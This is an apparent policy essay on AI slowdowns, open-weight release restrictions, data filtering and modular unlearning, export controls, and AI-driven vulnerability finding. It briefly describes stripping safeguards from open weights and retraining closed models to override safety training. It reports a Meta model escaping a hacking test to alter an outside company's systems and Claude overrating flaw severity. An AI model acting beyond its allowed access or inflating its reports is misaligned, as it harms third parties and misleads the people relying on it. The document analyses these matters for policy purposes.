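A company's pause can also be much longer than the delay it causes at the frontier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the main training run, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

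AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If half of that postponement carried over to open-weight models, they would arrive little more than a day later.

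One reason is that Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving methods, so the January run should start from a better position than the November run would have. Some readers on LessWrong suspected that the pause might delay Anthropic even less than it seemed to. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and planned to use the time and computing power for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

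Competition is another reason why a single company's pause does so little. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous ability on 1 March and OpenAI on 10 March. If Anthropic pauses for six weeks, OpenAI still reaches the ability on 10 March, so the pause delays the frontier by only nine days. If OpenAI would have got there first, Anthropic's pause doesn't delay the frontier at all. In the arithmetic above, d is the delay in the date when the first developer, whichever it is, reaches the ability.

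So Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week pause may hurt Anthropic and barely affect everyone else. The pause is better judged by whether it serves its stated purpose of making the next model's weights harder to steal. If it does, it could prevent a foreign rival from gaining months of progress at once, which would matter far more than two or three days.

Rules that apply to every leading company would do more. The table compares the pause with other proposals. The estimates come from versions of AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent of one another, and they use different milestones.

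| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off pretraining by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks, to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months, to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
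| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year, to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the waiting periods have modest effects because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. The cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the research itself. Companies would have to disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check these disclosures, and most of the computing power now used to make models more capable would go to serving customers and to safety research.

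These forecasts are about AI that automates research, and a slowdown might affect a particular hacking skill quite differently. The forecast delays range from days for one company's pause to about a year for a strict limit on all companies. If only American companies obeyed that limit, with a lag of six months and a pass-through of one half, a year's delay would postpone the open-weight model by six months and use up the head start. That would help with defences that people can build in advance, but not with those that depend on early access to the new model.

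Parrack thinks a steadier pace might not slow the United States much overall, if at all, because accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This may reassure people who worry about China, but it weakens the case for a slowdown as protection against misuse. If careful development reaches dangerous abilities as soon as reckless development does, it doesn't delay attackers' access to them.

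### Would China slow down too?

AI Futures Project expects a US-only slowdown to gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he insists on keeping export controls and says little about an international agreement in his November essay.

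China's first public response was to dismiss the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's September essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and China objected to that framing without saying whether it would accept a different proposal. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

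Relations improved a little afterwards. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed to set up with China, which was announced around a state visit in September. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't commit either to slowing AI development.

The clearest act of restraint by a Chinese developer so far is Z.ai's decision to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The delay shows that a Chinese company will hold back weights for safety reasons, at least briefly, but it isn't evidence that one would slow its training.

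China's goals may leave some room for a deal. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A government with those priorities might accept a limit on the most advanced research more readily than one that expects the first superintelligence to give its builder a decisive advantage. But the same priorities favour cheap, capable models that many companies can adapt, and those models raise concerns about misuse.

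The terms would be difficult to agree on in any case. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. A mutual slowdown with full pass-through would preserve the American lead for as long as the slowdown lasted. Defenders would want this because it would postpone the danger without shortening their head start, but if Salib is right, China would refuse. The two countries could instead let China catch up and then hold both to the same ceiling. Defenders would then have no head start over a Chinese open-weight model unless the agreement also covered when developers may publish weights.

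## Would restricting open-weight releases work better?

Restricting releases would address misuse more directly than slowing frontier development, but it would work only if every developer able to publish a comparable model complied. No single government can enforce that, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and others work in America and Europe. Even without full compliance, a restriction could give defenders some time. Developers may eventually be able to train models without the most dangerous biology data, so that they would not have to choose between withholding the weights and risking misuse in that field.

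### What a developer can do after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way, because existing copies would have kept working. The same difference runs through most safeguards:

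| Safeguard | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user tricks the model | Anyone with a copy can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Anyone with a copy can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer controls them | Only hosting and cloud companies can apply them |
| Fixing a fault | One update reaches every user | Each owner decides whether to update |
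| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts | Lasts unless someone teaches the model what it missed |

Few people need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Concordia AI and Z.ai point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it on harmless data.

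Closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Several companies let customers retrain closed models through an online service, and researchers have used such services to override safety training. But these companies can watch for this and close a customer's account.

For these reasons, Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it. They would also set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model, because no later safeguard would catch dangers the tests missed.

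### Can developers make the weights themselves safer?

The most promising method is to remove hazardous text from the training data, because nobody can recover knowledge that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtered models resist harmful retraining much better than models given safeguards only after training.

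However, filtering has had uneven results. Researchers at OpenAI found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for removing a whole field of science than for removing a narrow topic. It also can't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document to work from.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that can find software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. Z.ai also built up GLM-5.3's hacking skill through practice, which filtering its training text would not have prevented.

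Other methods change a model after its main training. Some developers try to embed refusals so deeply that removing them would take almost as much work as training the model again. Others try *unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and researchers have recovered it with very little effort. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining take a lot of work.

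A newer idea is to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published file. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which AE Studio and Anthropic developed. The model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always changes the virology module but changes the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

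The team's main experiment used models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data from the start, and the subject was much harder to restore by retraining than it was after unlearning.

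The researchers scored each model on a withheld subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it did equally well. A perfect score is 0, and a fully trained ordinary model scores 1. When half the training data had no labels marking sensitive subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM clearly did better, but 0.60 is still far from 0, especially since models learn most early in training. More encouragingly, with full labels, both methods removed more of the withheld ability as the models got larger.

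The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The researchers tested only a small amount of hostile retraining, and they expect that a more determined effort would recover part of the ability. They measured how well the models predicted text but did not test what the models could do with their knowledge. The cybersecurity text came from academic papers, so it is unclear whether deleting the cybersecurity module would stop a model from building exploits.

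If the method works on large models, a company could train one model, sell the full version to vetted customers and publish a version with some of the weights withheld. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding weights undermines the purpose of an open release, and that sending them securely to many groups of users becomes impractical. The first objection matters less if the alternative is to publish nothing.

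### The case for restricting releases

Until such methods work on large models, developers can most reliably keep a dangerous ability from unsupervised users by not releasing the weights of any model that has it. A release can't be undone, so a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is has good reason to wait, although users miss the benefits of open weights in the meantime.

Each developer also makes this decision alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI trained versions of the model to do malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had found a serious danger and held its model back,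 the public might have faced much the same danger from those models a few weeks later. This supports a rule for all developers over voluntary restraint.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) against banning open-weight models as a class. He would instead outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety assessment.

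### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft and its co-signatories argue in the open letter of 24 July 2026 that restrictions would do more harm than good. Open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier-model prices. Customers can keep their data on their own computers and aren't tied to one supplier. The signatories include companies that publish models, such as Meta and Mistral, but also the security firm CrowdStrike.

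These are strong arguments against banning all open-weight models. They are weaker against a rule that covers only the few most dangerous ones, since a hospital or law firm could still use the rest. But such a rule would remove some of the pressure on closed models' prices, because the most capable open-weight models exert the most.

On safety, the letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe. Thieves can steal them, criminals can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few companies control all the advanced models, each company is also a single point of failure.

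There was soon more evidence that closed models fail. MacCarthy describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test and altered an outside company's systems. The model was able to get online because the testing firm, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began offering the model to the public. Publishing the weights would not have revealed the accident, because it happened in a private test. Mandatory incident reports would do more to expose such failures.

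Independent scrutiny is a better argument for openness. Japan's AI Safety Institute and Epoch AI could both run GLM-5.3 without Z.ai supervising them, and they learned a lot about what it can do, but only after its release. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a limit. Users want the repaired version of a flawed program, but a criminal whose model helps with cyberattacks has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse.

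Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He rejected a ban on open weights and agreed with the signatories about competition, wider access and customer control. But he read them as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he disputed both claims. He gave the example of biology, where defences take years to build.

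His summary makes the letter sound more certain than it is. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they stated flatly that open models strengthen defence. Neither side offered measurements. Amodei proposes mandatory tests for open and closed models, with weaker models exempt, and wants these tests to settle such questions. He says the testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

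Open and closed models can get different results even when they are held to the same standard. Suppose an open and a closed model can both give dangerous help with a pathogen, but the closed model's safeguards block nearly every attempt to get it. If examiners test only raw ability, both models fail, but if they test both with safeguards on, both may pass, even though people will remove the open model's safeguards after its release. A sensible test would measure how much help an attacker could actually get, and the open model would fail that test more often.

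The United States has so far done the opposite. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the country's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense for a company like Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that had the accident.

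### Could anyone enforce a restriction?

As Amodei argued, a ban on business use would miss the people who cause the concern. A ban on publishing and hosting dangerous weights would reach more of them. MacCarthy notes that people usually download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these. Some people would still find copies, but governments ban many things that criminals can still obtain. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is much more hostile to restrictions but also argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to act.

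A ban on open-weight models would work best against casual users and models too large to run at home. It would work less well against a criminal group that keeps a private copy or rents servers abroad, and it would become less effective as smaller models gained the same abilities. A ban imposed before a model's weights are published would therefore be much more useful than one imposed afterward.

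But governments can only stop developers within their reach from publishing models. Attackers need just one good model, so a ban delays them only until the first developer outside it publishes one. Suppose an American company would publish a model with some dangerous ability in June, and a Chinese company would publish an equally capable one in August. An American ban would delay attackers by two months. If the Chinese company were going to publish first, the ban wouldn't delay them at all. The second case is closer to the situation in 2026, since the most capable downloadable models have come from China.

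The American ban could also reduce American influence over the safety of open-weight models in the long run. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups around the world to build on Chinese models instead.

MacCarthy agrees that developers abroad are the main gap and proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow, shared dangers. To gain leverage, the United States would require every model on its market to meet its safety rules. That requirement should put less pressure on a company that mainly gives its models away than on one that sells access to them in America.

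The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may be a further obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, which would help the system survive a challenge in court.

### What export controls can reach

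Export controls are laws that require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Khawam, writing in Lawfare, thinks they can still work at chokepoints, which are places where a government can stop something.

A government can restrict access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It couldn't have done this if it had published the models' weights, because other people could have kept running their own copies. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody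 thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

A rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them worldwide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls.

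Closing the gap would be difficult. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, but would do little about domestic misuse. The government never enforced the 2025 rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

In the same document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed new restrictions on exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government aims to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips.

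Controlling access to computing power is probably the best way to restrict foreign open-weight models, because a company can't publish a model that it couldn't train. But these controls are an imprecise way to prevent misuse, because they hold back a company's safe models as well as its dangerous ones and apply whether or not it intends to publish the weights.

### How small risks add up

Even a government that could block releases would need a standard for deciding which ones to block. The usual standard, marginal risk, makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a model that is no better than a free alternative protects nobody.

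It works less well for a series of decisions. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Over two years, developers publish eight models, each of which adds 0.04 points to the risk from the models before it. The regulator approves all eight. No single approval looks reckless, but together the models add 0.32 points, which is about the increase in pandemic risk implied by Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year.

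One solution is to measure every release against a fixed starting point and limit the total. With a limit of 0.2 points, the regulator would approve five models and reject the sixth. Nobody can measure these risks that precisely, but a regulator could still ask both how much the latest model adds and how much more an amateur can do now than two years ago. Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly advise developers to check periodically whether cumulative progress should change the threshold for release.

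How much risk an open release seems to add also depends on what it is compared with. Publishing a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to people whom a closed model's safeguards would have stopped, even if a developer could argue that the release adds nothing new because a closed model already has the same ability. If two developers are about to publish similar open models, each may be right that its own release will make little difference, because the other model will be available anyway.

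Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. That saves small developers a lot of work, but the standard loosens as the frontier advances. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was alarming in April 2026. A year or two later, it might count as well below the frontier but would be just as useful to a criminal. A relative standard therefore also needs an absolute limit, and Concordia AI and Z.ai do include fixed "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable.

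### Tiers, delays and risk zones

Several proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release.

| Option | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Publishes weaker models freely and sets stricter conditions for stronger ones | An approved user could leak the weights |
| Staged delay | Offers the model on its own servers first and publishes the weights later | Ends in the same permanent release |
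| Risk zones | Publishes, limits or suspends a release according to an assessment | Depends on judgement and voluntary compliance |
| Partial release | Publishes the model without its dangerous modules | Unproven on large models |

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get access to restricted medical databases. But a single leak would make the model available to everyone. If 1,000 organisations receive the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Limiting access to ten organisations would reduce that to about 1%, but the release would then barely be open.

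Legal conditions don't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. A tiered system should therefore keep the most dangerous models on servers the developer controls, where approved users can work with them without holding a copy.

A staged delay is easier to arrange. While the model is only on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, fix problems and reconsider publishing the weights. Security teams can use the model before attackers have private copies, as Z.ai's partners did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. The right length for the delay depends on what defenders need to do. Two weeks may be enough to repair some urgent software flaws, but not to prepare for a new pathogen.

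Concordia AI and Z.ai offer a more systematic way to decide. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer releases a green-zone model in full, releases a yellow-zone model in stages or only to selected users, and suspends the release of a red-zone model.

A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. This is the right test, though a demanding one. But the framework uses an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each of the four factors, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A developer that is losing customers to a rival also has a reason to rate its model green. Outside reviewers would help, and the framework calls for independent audits of models that exceed the closed frontier,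 but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai itself had published, did not clearly exceed it.

### Gold's opposite proposal

Jake Gold, a software engineer, wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He asked Amodei to support one in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), on the day Amodei called for slowing the frontier. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on release day, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Models that companies use only internally would be exempt.

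Gold believes this would slow the race and that the leading companies would capture other kinds of regulation, because only they understand the technology well enough to help write the rules.

Gold doesn't explain how openness would slow AI development, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If any cloud company can sell access to a model that cost a billion dollars to train, its developer will have trouble earning the billion back. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also published *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. The leading companies kept advancing in 2026 with open-weight competitors only months behind. But the investment may be worthwhile only because of those few months of exclusive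 sales, which Gold's law would eliminate.

If Ball is right, one drawback of restricting open-weight releases is that it could leave the leading companies with more money to spend on advancing the frontier, because it would protect them from competition from free models.

For misuse, the effect of Gold's law depends on how much it slows progress. Suppose open-weight models would otherwise stay six months behind the frontier, and companies offer each new model to the public as soon as they finish it. Without the law, an ability that the frontier would reach in T months at today's pace would become downloadable in month T + 6. If the law made frontier progress half as fast, the ability would become downloadable in month 2T, so attackers would get it sooner if T is less than six and later if T is more than six. If the law cut the speed of progress by only a fifth, they would get every ability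 less than two years away sooner. In all these cases, defenders would lose their head start unless they had access before the public release.

The exemption for internal models is an obvious way around the law, although Gold writes that there would be nothing in it "to game or dodge". The law would make a public release less profitable, so a company might keep its best model for its own research or, depending on how the law defined "the public", sell it only to selected customers. Internal models are the ones that help build their successors, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

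## What would defenders do with more time?

Defenders used their first head start mostly to find software flaws, and they found them far faster than anyone could fix them. A few more months would help, but at the autumn 2026 rate of repair, defenders would fix only a small part of the backlog in that time. In biology, the main defences take years to put in place and mostly don't need the newest AI model, so starting early matters more than gaining a few months at the end.

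### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between frontier and widely available models an *adaptation buffer*. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner agrees that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks it is a mistake to try to contain such abilities indefinitely. The best model at any given time needs a huge computing cluster, which a government can find and watch. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Once one developer has reached that level, reaching it again takes less and less computing power, until a gaming computer is enough. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium.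 Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner favours delaying the spread, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while. The other way to lengthen the buffer, which restricts no one, is to get better at forecasting dangerous abilities so that people can start work sooner. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that seize control, because people have no experience of adapting to those.

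In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restricting AI companies relies on one barrier, which could fail if a single discovery made training cheaper. Screening DNA orders or paying people to report software flaws protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

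Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. *Fuzzers*, which bombard a program with unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. The comparison is also imperfect because GLM-5.3 can do much of the work of turning a crash into an attack, which fuzzers leave to a skilled person.

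They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a problem for their own proposal and equally for a slowdown, which would rely on the same institutions to use the extra time.

Neither essay rejects a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They differ from supporters of a slowdown mainly over what defenders lack. A delay is valuable in itself if defenders lack time, but if they lack staff, money or motivation, they may be no better prepared when it ends.

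### What the first head start produced

Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the best-documented test. By 22 May, about six weeks after it began, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which provides network services to many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in the Firefox version two releases earlier.

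Outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting it to Anthropic's public record. But Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and publishes a running count of what happens to those findings. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures:

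| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The rows aren't a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. Only 1,862 reports came through the reviewing firms, although those firms had confirmed more than three times as many findings. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

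The security firm VulnCheck is much more critical of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the numbers look like "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed.

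According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's count is 217 because it includes only findings that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's is 629 because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher number is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

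OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on repair. *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools in June that write patches as well as find flaws. In a related project, Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote a patch for each. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

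### Where the work gets stuck

A flaw stops being dangerous only after someone has found it, checked it, fixed it and installed the fix. Finding flaws is no longer the slow step, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company therefore began offering projects a free scanner and letting their maintainers check the results themselves.

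That moves the work from Anthropic to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that curl had published, VulnCheck reports that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor ones, and nine hadn't been decided. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed across all projects, but they count a bug as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or sees no need to fix it.

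Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

Fixing a flaw can be fairly quick once someone gets to it. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview. But they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then, and the average leaves out the other 455. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

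Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic also says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The contrast suggests that open-source projects lack people to do the work more than they lack good models.

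jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, argues that installation is the hardest step. Critical systems may need a technician on site, or a gradual rollout to avoid downtime, and a repaired version of Linux is no use to a power grid running Windows Server 2012. Infosecurity Magazine carried a finding by Moody's in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Users who are slow to install a fix may even be worse off for a while, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its repair, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox.

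A coordinated repair can avoid much of this, but it takes effort. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how researchers at Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Maintainers, researchers and security providers then spent two months responding, and companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the public announcement. Few of the thousands of other flaws will get that much attention.

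### How much would extra months help?

Anthropic had counted 421 fixes when Garrity wrote in early September and 629 by 2 November, or roughly 100 more a month. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws remained unfixed. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix them all, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. A three-month delay would let them fix about 300, or 7%. If extra staff or better patch-writing tools tripled the rate, they could fix about 900 in the same three months.

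This makes the task look easier than it is because most of the possible flaws haven't reached maintainers yet. It also makes the task look harder than it is because many reports are false alarms or describe minor bugs, and attackers ignore most flaws. At the 1.4% rate mentioned earlier, they exploited only about 1,400 of the 100,000 or so recorded in 2026 by mid-November. If defenders could tell in advance which flaws attackers would choose, a few months might be plenty.

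Of the 442 flaws Anthropic was credited with finding, VulnCheck knew of only two that had been exploited, and it takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the others in time, which is the purpose of a head start.

A head start helps defenders less if attackers find the same flaws during it. In the PHP case, the security company Wiz found the same flaws independently, and Garrity lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If defenders keep finding the same flaws separately, attackers probably can too. VulnCheck also thinks other people are increasingly finding flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, because duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the increase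 is not evidence of what outsiders are finding.

Anthropic seems to expect this. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to give 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. Many maintainers would then have less time to fix serious flaws.

The benefit to defenders also depends on what is delayed. Withholding a model's weights gives them more time to fix the flaws they already know about. Slowing frontier development lets them fix more of those flaws before a stronger model finds others, but it also delays that model's help. Meanwhile, attackers can search the same code with GLM-5.3.

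### The case for wider access

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks defenders need better tools more than they need time. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe opposes restricting either kind of model, despite having considered the open-weight GLM-5.2 a greater emergency than Mythos.

Saxe argues that attackers already have good models, so restrictions mainly hold back defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before releasing it. They may also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, even though some attackers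 would use them. Otherwise, much of the world's software could come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on its servers, which Saxe considers a far greater risk.

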